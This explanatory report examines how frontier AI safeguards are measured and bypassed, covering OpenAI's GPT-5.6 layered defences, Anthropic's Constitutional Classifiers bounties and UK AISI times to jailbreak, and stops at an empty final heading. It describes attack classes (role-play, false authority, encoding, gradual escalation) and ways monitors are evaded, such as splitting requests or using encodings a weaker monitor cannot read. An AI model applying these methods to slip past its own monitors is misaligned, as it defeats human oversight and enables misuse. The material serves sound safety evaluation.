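# Jailbreak robustness of frontier AI models: why safeguards that pass the developer's tests can still be bypassed quickly by outside testers

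## What a jailbreak is and what safeguards consist of

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI model give help its developer meant to block. Frontier models are the most capable large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, forbid certain uses, especially help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards are all the measures meant to prevent a model from giving such help. Before a release, developers attack their own safeguards and bring in outsiders to do the same, which is called red teaming. They usually report that the attacks they know of no longer work, but outside testers often find a new jailbreak within hours.

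Both reports can be true at once. Seeing how takes a closer look at what the testers attack and what they count as success.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Definitions of "jailbreak" differ in how much an attacker has to defeat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released that July, defines jailbreaks as prompts that get around refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines them more loosely, as user input intended to circumvent "safety constraints". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies the term to any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and uses "bypass" as a synonym.

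The difference has caused at least one public dispute. When a researcher showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 continuing to answer despite its own refusals, the company told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because separate classifiers guard against the worst risks. A classifier is a second model, or a detector that reads the main model's internal state, which flags or blocks harmful inputs and outputs. The wider meaning is more useful for judging misuse, because an attacker who persuades the model to answer gains very little if a classifier cuts off the answer.

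Whether something counts as a jailbreak also depends on where the developer drew the line. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign uses, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This causes over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, but it also means that many tricks only get an attacker into the margin. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A tester and a developer can therefore disagree in good faith, with the tester announcing a jailbreak that the developer considers trivial.

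OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Testers disagree about how broadly a jailbreak must work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field of misuse. An industry rating scheme gives its top score for scope to a jailbreak that works across at least two unrelated categories of attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

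OpenAI worries mostly about universal jailbreaks because, it says, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. For an attacker who needs a new trick for every exchange, the difficulty grows exponentially by OpenAI's account. If, for example, each trick works 90% of the time, the chance of fifty successes in a row is about 1 in 200 (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). But this assumes that one failure ends the attack. An attacker who can retry failed steps needs only about 56 attempts on average to complete all fifty (50/0.9). The case for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on how the developer responds to users whose attempts keep failing.

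### Prompt injection and retrained weights

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but normally the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes prompt injection to developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, even though current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. Usage is inconsistent here too. OpenAI also tests "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and this is close to a jailbreak.

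Jailbreaks and prompt injections need separate measurements. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the company Gray Swan in which prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Neither figure measures how the model would respond to a user who asks for help with a weapon.

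Nemotron is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further until it stops refusing, and then needs no clever input. The downloaded copy also runs without any safeguards the developer has placed around its own hosted version. Timm and colleagues point out that providers of hosted models can add layers of defence beyond the model's own training, and usually do.

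### One request through the GPT-5.6 safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers protections in the model and in the system around it. Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, has both. Suppose a user with an ordinary account asks Sol to find weaknesses in another company's live computer systems and chain them into a working break-in. OpenAI's policy prohibits this.

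Sol's refusal training is the first safeguard to apply. The model processes the whole conversation, including any standing instructions, and usually refuses a blunt request. But safety training covers a limited range of phrasings, and the model cannot independently verify who a user claims to be. Kumari, in *Explained*, a primer for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, adds that developers train models both to be helpful and to refuse, and that attackers exploit the tension between the two aims. Output also varies between runs, so a prompt that fails once may work when repeated.

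If a cover story succeeds and Sol begins to answer, activation classifiers monitor its activations, the internal numbers the model computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user, and a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If the check finds harm, the answer ends; otherwise the text resumes. OpenAI introduced this layer with GPT-5.6, keeps it for higher-risk uses, and trains it separately for each model because activation patterns differ. The smallest model in the family, Luna, does not have it. Monitoring activations should make the wording of a request matter less, though it probably still matters. The classifiers may miss an attack that produces a pattern unlike those in their training data, and the text also resumes if the separate check wrongly judges harmful content to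 be harmless.

Every conversation also passes through a two-stage monitor. The first stage is a fast topic classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It doesn't assess intent, so our user's request and a student's homework on network security should both trigger it. The second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so a request that is disguised or split into innocent-looking pieces is most likely to evade the monitor at the first stage. On Sol, OpenAI runs two kinds of topic classifier, one of them based on activations, and a flag from either is enough to send the conversation to the second stage.

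The second stage is a slower reasoning monitor, which OpenAI trained to classify responses under a written taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. It is stricter than the refusal training, and for ordinary accounts it also blocks some dual-use work, such as large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities, that OpenAI allows vetted security professionals to do. Classification is difficult because a hired security tester and a thief may use the same code, and the monitor has to classify it from the text. On a deliberately hard test set, the two stages together missed about a fifth of the cybersecurity cases.

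If the user gets past all of this, or keeps trying, account-level enforcement remains. It is based on patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, and can lead to closer automated review, human review, tighter blocking, suspension or a ban. The argument about narrow jailbreaks depends on this layer because it gives failed attempts consequences. OpenAI calls it a coarse tool. Evidence takes time to accumulate, and an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts leaves less of a pattern in each. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can tag traffic with an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business, but the tag is optional.

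How much an extra layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the others. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI therefore trained Sol's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers. Anthropic's Fable 5 relies on a similar mix of access controls, safety training, classifiers and later monitoring.

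### The broad classes of attack

Role-play wraps a request in a fiction, and false authority attributes it to someone with a right to ask. Disguising or encoding the text changes how a request is written, so that a filter misses it but the model can still interpret it. Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards the target over several turns, so that no single message looks alarming. In an automated search, a program generates and tests many variants and keeps those that work.

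Attackers mix these freely. Timm and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. They rewrote most of the blocks because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. They think the underlying mechanism carries over from one attack to the next. Blocking a published prompt may therefore not stop reworded versions that use the same mechanism.

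A static attack is one the tester fixes in advance, while an adaptive attack changes depending on how the target reacts. A static attack can have several turns. Timm and colleagues send some prewritten follow-up messages and class the attack as static because the model's replies can't change them. They left adaptive methods out of their first round of tests because a new search against every target takes far more resources, but they acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to make little progress.

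### Who tests, and with what access

Internal testers are the developer's own staff. Hired testers are outsiders whom the developer pays or invites, and independent testers choose their own tests and publish without the developer's approval. These labels fit pieces of work better than organisations, because one organisation can do both hired and independent testing. Gray Swan runs private evaluations for AI companies and also funds and runs public ones, over which it has full editorial control (Gray Swan, 2026). FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers, as its head explains (Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*), and also ranks those developers' models in public.

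Access matters at least as much as independence. The US standards institute NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on AI classifies them partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. A tester with black-box access has only what an ordinary user has, while one with grey-box access also gets some of the internals. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations the safety monitor's written reasoning and live feedback on the classifiers' labels. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that OpenAI invited to test the model, received these and the exact wording of the policy.

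A grey-box tester learns at once which layer stopped an attempt, while a real attacker has to guess. Grey-box testing therefore finds holes faster, which is its purpose, but its results probably understate how long a real attacker would need to find the same bypass. However, there are many real attackers, and they have no deadline.

### What the figures measure

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that get harmful help. Tests differ in what they count. Timm and colleagues take one fixed jailbreak and count the harmful requests on which it works. In one of its tests, OpenAI counts the hacking exercises that an attacker can complete from start to finish, over hundreds of steps, with a jailbreak in place. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets, as in Gray Swan's "within 15 attacks", and on which system is attacked.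 OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluation on the model without its full production safeguards, so a poor score there doesn't necessarily mean that a customer could get the same answer.

Time to jailbreak is the hours of tester effort needed to find a working jailbreak, usually a universal one. It is closer to what an attacker would want to know, but it varies with the tester's skill, access and experience. OpenAI notes that its regular red-teamers carry knowledge over from one model to the next, so the hours counted for a new model leave out some of the effort involved. If testers find no jailbreak, the hours spent give only a rough lower bound. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, but that total combines the hours of government testers, private organisations and internal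 teams, some of whom presumably duplicated each other's work.

OpenAI reported that, before launching GPT-5.6, it had mitigated every finding from the four private organisations. The same document reported that UK AISI, which had often needed only hours to build a universal jailbreak, expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Both can be true because OpenAI's claim covers only the attacks those four organisations had found, while UK AISI was forecasting attacks that nobody had found yet. So when a developer says that a model has passed red teaming, readers need to know which attacks and requests the claim covers, how much effort the testers put in, and what access they had.

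## What developers test before release

Before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, OpenAI tested the parts of the system both separately and together. It attacked the model without the classifiers and monitors that protect the public version, and measured how many risky conversations the monitor catches. It also used automated searches and paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks against the whole system, which is what a real attacker faces. How robust GPT-5.6 looks depends a lot on which of these results one reads.

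### The model without its classifiers

In the simplest tests, OpenAI gives the model risky requests and checks how it responds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an update that August, reports that Sol scored 98.1% on cybersecurity requests from real use and 99.8% on synthetic ones. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about the next model, reports that Sol's refusal rate was only 59% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The jailbreak tests use different requests, so jailbreaking alone doesn't explain the gap, but a score near 100% on the simpler tests clearly doesn't predict a similar score on the jailbreak tests.

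OpenAI published the 59% figure almost two months after GPT-5.6 came out. In July OpenAI had reported a different jailbreak test, in which simulated attackers probe the model over several turns, adjust to its replies and escalate. The strategies came from OpenAI's own red teaming. The test gives a worst-case score, in which the model succeeds at a given budget of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a harsh standard, because a model that resists 91.5% of attempts would resist eight in a row only about half the time (0.915^8 ≈ 0.49) if the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, so the true figure could be well above or below this. A large budget also gives the grader more chances to wrongly mark an answer as unsafe, and one such mistake is enough for the model to fail.

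Sol did about as well on this test as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive", and repeated both the test and the caveat for the August versions. In biology, Sol avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but it was also much less likely to refuse harmless questions about advanced biology. So by OpenAI's own measures, Sol itself was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, and most of OpenAI's improvements for GPT-5.6 were in the safeguards around the model.

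For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI again tested the model without production safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One is a static set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that this lowers the older models' scores, so part of Astra's lead on that set comes from how the prompts were written. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

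The adaptive test also included attackers that Astra had not trained against, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the training attackers. Astra improved on earlier models against these attackers too. This is much better evidence than a test on familiar attacks, because it shows that some resistance carries over to new ones. But OpenAI supplied all the attackers, and outsiders may think of attacks that none of them would produce.

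### What the monitor catches

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6's two-stage monitor flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The test set was deliberately hard. It combined borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hadn't yet seen in use. Specialists in both fields checked the examples.

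OpenAI also reports recall separately for users' prompts and the model's answers. In cybersecurity, recall is 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for answers. The overall figure of 80.6% is higher than both, so it presumably counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks made independent errors, together they would miss only about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), but they missed 19.4%. Checking the prompt as well as the answer therefore adds very little in cybersecurity, apparently because both checks fail on mostly the same cases. The pattern is the same in biology, where the checks missed 5.2% of cases, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent.

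The 19.4% doesn't measure an attacker's chance of getting through. The test used borderline examples, which are harder for the monitor to judge than a blatant request. But nobody revised the examples in response to the monitor's decisions, as a persistent attacker would, so the monitor would do worse against that kind of attacker.

Recall is also an incomplete measure, because a developer can always raise it by blocking more, and OpenAI's table of results doesn't include a false alarm rate. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and concedes that this can get in the way of harmless users. It lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

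### The automated search for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a GPU (a type of chip that runs AI models), to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this much work. The search combined several optimisation and reinforcement-learning methods, in which a program repeatedly improves its attacks based on how well they work.

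OpenAI tested how useful a jailbreak would be to an attacker by counting how many tasks the model could complete with it on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks with no jailbreak, and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak from the search and blocking off. Many jailbreaks make a model noticeably worse at the task, so one that barely reduces its skill is serious. With blocking on, in OpenAI's first internal campaign, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks using the same jailbreak. The rate fell to 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations.

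OpenAI reports this 0% only "for this attack", which its engineers already knew about when they designed the mitigations. A filter that merely recognised this attack would score 0%, and so would a thorough repair of the underlying weakness. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to repeat the whole search on the updated system and report the best attack it found. The figure also covers only cybersecurity tasks, and a person may think of an approach that the search methods would never generate.

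OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make them hard to find. The 0% figure doesn't measure that difficulty. A more useful measure would be how many of the 700,000 hours passed before the search found the 10% attack, and how many it would take to find another one now. OpenAI reports only the total, but it plans to continue automated red teaming while the model is in use, so it may eventually have the second figure.

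### Five weeks of hired testing

OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations grey-box access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June, five weeks before launch, through a connection that otherwise behaved like the real product. The testers concentrated on universal jailbreaks. To qualify, an attack had to produce prohibited output on several examples, with separate grading rules for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI then tried the qualifying attacks on longer tests, including CyberGym, because it most wanted to block attacks that keep working through a long task. It improved the safeguards as reports came in, so it could say at launch that it had mitigated every finding.

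This is probably better evidence than the automated search, because skilled people with extra access attacked something close to the finished product. But OpenAI's account of the exercise doesn't include the number of jailbreaks they found, the time each one took, or whether the testers were still finding them in the last week. A falling rate of findings would suggest that jailbreaks were getting scarce, while a steady rate up to the deadline would suggest that plenty remained. OpenAI could have truthfully reported in either case that it had mitigated everything the testers found. UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests.

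Each fix during testing changes the system, so testers had presumably spent the least time attacking the version that was released. OpenAI's regular red-teamers also bring what they learned on earlier models. That experience makes them efficient, but a settled group may develop shared habits, and a newcomer without those habits might start with different attacks.

In the August update, OpenAI gave the new versions of Sol and Luna the safeguards it had developed for the July ones. It retested the models' refusals but refers readers to the July document for the monitor's performance. The five weeks of hired testing were also on the earlier versions. Most of the results should carry over if the safeguards are the same, but this isn't guaranteed because the activation classifiers are specific to each model.

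### Anthropic's trials in early 2025

Anthropic's research papers give much more detail about testers' effort, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model turns the list into many synthetic conversations, and the team rewrites these in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains classifiers on the results. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier keeps rescoring the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

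To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they find. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants worked for about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got acceptable answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful participant got answers to six across all of their attempts.

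Even the partial successes were often weaker than they seemed, because many of the best reports worked by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that picked up points from the automated grader. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than thirty succeeded on the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have produced quite different results.

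One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack depended on a bug that let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair when evaluating only the classifier, but the bug would have been just as useful to an attacker as a classifier failure.

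The trial provided good evidence that classifiers add a lot to refusal training. When the team replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, about 16% succeeded on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure was probably low because the participants had reworded their prompts so much. The comparison is also somewhat biased in favour of these particular classifiers, because the participants had been trying to beat them and they had already blocked many of the prompts.

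The prototype's bigger problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version to block information on chemical weapons. Compared with running the model without classifiers, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, reports that 4.4% of automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against it, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. The bounty participants had spent their thousands of hours of red teaming on the prototype and had never attacked the version with the low refusal rate.

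In February 2025 Anthropic filled part of this gap with a week-long public challenge to get a Claude model protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline-universal one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful attacks were of familiar types, such as encoding, role-play and replacing sensitive words with innocent ones.

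The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and the invited testers found none in 4,720 hours. This difference is weak evidence that the public was better at finding them. If testers in both trials found universal jailbreaks at random, at the public challenge's rate, a 4,720-hour trial would still find none about 28% of the time (e^−1.28 ≈ 0.28).

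### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this time using a version with a low refusal rate. Bounty participants found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, and estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The contrast with the prototype suggests that much of the prototype's apparent strength came from its high refusal rate, although the questions and the underlying model had also changed.

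The two classifiers were vulnerable because one checked the input and the other checked only the output. An attacker could scatter the request through a longer text and have the model disguise its answer. These attacks also reduced the model's performance. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on an ordinary science benchmark, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. By comparison, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak lowered Sol's score on CyberGym by only 0.6 percentage points. The benchmarks are very different, but Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find new methods that reduce performance less.

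To fix this, the team used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question that led to it. That context makes disguised answers easier to detect. The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the old pair of classifiers. As a first step to reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges.

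In the final version, a linear probe screens the traffic. A probe is a very simple detector that uses activations the main model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines both scores. The team found that a probe and a separate classifier share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do, so the combination catches more.

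The table shows the results for the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the classifiers (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
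| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large and well supported. Anthropic ran the final version of the safeguard on a month of real traffic, and it flagged about one query in 2,000. With running costs this low and so few queries flagged, a developer could leave the safeguard on for all users.

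There is much less evidence that the final version is also the most robust. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal one. But if it were exactly as weak as the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would still produce only 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The evidence that it is more robust than the 2025 design is stronger, because at that design's rate, testers would find one or none only about 12% of the time. However, the team changed the bounties and replaced half of the questions between testing the first two systems and the last two.

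Test results also depend on who does the testing. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage version. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore measured only what its participants would do for a maximum of $35,000. The final version may be better, but the test that found no universal jailbreaks for it was the same kind of bounty.

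### What each company discloses

It is hard to tell from these documents which company's safeguards are stronger. In its research papers, Anthropic reports hours, queries, prize money and the failures of its own earlier systems, but the tests used sets of eight or ten questions in a chat. OpenAI tested longer cybersecurity work but published far less about what its hired testers found. Anthropic doesn't always give as much detail as it does in its research papers. For Claude Fable 5, for example, it reported testing hours only as a single combined total.

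OpenAI now also keeps past jailbreaks as regression tests, rerunning them on each new system to check that they still fail. It did this for Astra, along with a new round of automated attacks. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. A shared rating would make it easier to compare the severity of individual findings. Comparing the safeguards themselves would also require companies to publish how many jailbreaks their testers found and how long each one took to find.

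## What expert teams at public institutes found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published how long its testers took to jailbreak several models. It began testing frontier models in November 2023 and does so at companies' invitation. Because it attacks systems from several developers, its results are easier to compare than the developers' own.

AISI's first published results on safeguards, from May 2024, showed that simple attacks broke all four models it tested. That November, AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI found several ways to jailbreak it, according to Raconteur, a British business publication. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found a universal jailbreak for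 every system whose safeguards it attacked.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies counted a jailbreak as universal only if it keeps working through the many exchanges a harmful project would take. AISI found that the answers it got from such jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Its jailbreaks were therefore more useful to an attacker than many of those reported in the bounty program for Anthropic's prototype, which relied on rewording the questions until they were almost harmless.

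### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's main evidence that safeguards are improving is a comparison of two leading models released six months apart. AISI measured how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal attack that made each model comply at a high rate with requests for help with biological misuse. The red-teamer needed 10 minutes for the older model and over seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

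The tester broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the newer model. The 10 minutes spent on the older model therefore excludes the time it took to devise the public attack. If that took seven hours, for example, the two models may have been about equally hard to break from scratch. This wouldn't matter to an attacker, who could have looked up the same attack. But the seven hours spent on the newer model is only the time the first person needed to break it. If someone published the new jailbreak, others might need only minutes to break the model with it, until the developer blocked it.

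AISI doesn't name the two models. If they came from different companies, some of the 40-fold difference could be due to the companies rather than to progress over six months. Each model also has only one measurement, and another tester might have been faster or slower.

Experts achieved these times, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. AISI also cautions that this comparison measures compliance, which doesn't show whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice.

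Some of the progress is probably still real. A model that specialists can break only by inventing a new attack is better defended than one that falls to a public attack. AISI credits the progress to extra layers of defence that several companies had added, including OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's classifiers, and to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. The UK government described the results as "huge strides", while Davies told his audience that the field was a long way from solving the problem. He called time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

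Davies also expected attacks to become more complex, because his team had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of expert work harder to interpret, because a computer can do much of the searching unattended.

### Uneven protection

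Six months of progress made about as much difference as what the testers asked for. The table gives the approximate times from Davies's talk.

| What AISI compared | Easier target | Harder target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | about 30 |
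| Recent models from two providers, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | about 10 |

Companies have concentrated their safeguards on biology, and some safeguards, such as an additional monitoring model, may cover only one category of request. AISI adds that a category with fewer harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without annoying legitimate users. Cybersecurity is difficult to defend because it has many harmless uses. Even within a protected category, AISI found gaps where a model answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

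Davies thinks this unevenness explains much of the public confusion about jailbreaks. A company can report strong resistance in a model's safety document, and people can still post harmful output from the same model soon after release, because the posts involve requests that the company put much less effort into blocking. Readers therefore learn very little from a time to jailbreak unless they also know the category of request.

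The difference between providers also matters because attackers can choose which model to use. If two models are equally useful for a harmful project, but one takes 30 minutes to break and the other takes five hours, the second model's stronger safeguards protect its developer's reputation more than they protect the public. Strong safeguards on one model matter most when that model can do something the others can't.

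Open-weight models limit how long such an advantage can last. AISI found that it could bypass their safeguards about as quickly as those of the less well-defended closed models, and developers can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded. In 2026 AISI estimated that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay attackers' access to capabilities like these by only about that long. AISI argues that the delay is still valuable because defenders can use it to prepare.

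One possible defence for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI assessed this approach for protein models in October 2026 and found that the filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it.

### Capability and resistance

When Davies entered the field, some people expected jailbreaks to disappear as models became smarter, because a smart enough model would understand what the attacker was doing. AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, with their resistance to a selection of the competitors' attacks.

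More capable models were slightly more resistant to jailbreaks, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

The statistic alone is fairly weak support for that conclusion. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Raconteur reports 22 anonymised models, 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, probably for the same competition. With only 22 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.13 to 0.65, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. GPQA is also a narrow measure of capability, and Davies himself called it flawed.

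OpenAI's later reports further support AISI's conclusion. GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI changed its robustness training. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even more capable, but the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", which led the company to adjust the model's refusals of high-risk requests. This suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model harder to jailbreak.

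A model's greater capability can even help an attacker. AISI gives the example of a model that can process a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't. The attacker can then use that language or encoding to exchange messages with the model that the monitor can't interpret. A developer that upgrades the main model may therefore also have to upgrade the monitor to keep the same level of protection.

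### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's published safeguard results from 2026 are mostly about cyberattacks. That spring, its experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final fix.

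Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes AISI had needed a few months earlier for requests outside biology. This may mean OpenAI had extended serious protection to cybersecurity, but the comparison is only weak evidence because the 10-minute figure was for an unnamed model and a broad group of harmful requests, which may not have included the kind of cyber queries OpenAI supplied.

AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds. Between rounds, AISI reported the jailbreaks it had found and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours.

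Repeated rounds are more informative than a single test because each one also tests the earlier fixes. If only a few universal jailbreaks had existed, AISI should eventually have run out, and it hadn't by the launch. But OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were or how long each jailbreak took, so we can't tell whether jailbreaks were getting harder to find.

Some of these jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also didn't appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive hacking. An attacker using one wouldn't need a new jailbreak at each step, but would still have to avoid an account ban.

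AISI's separate capability tests indicate what such an attacker would gain. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had given it network access and told it to attack. The simulated networks were simpler than real ones, so these results don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

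### Models released since September 2026

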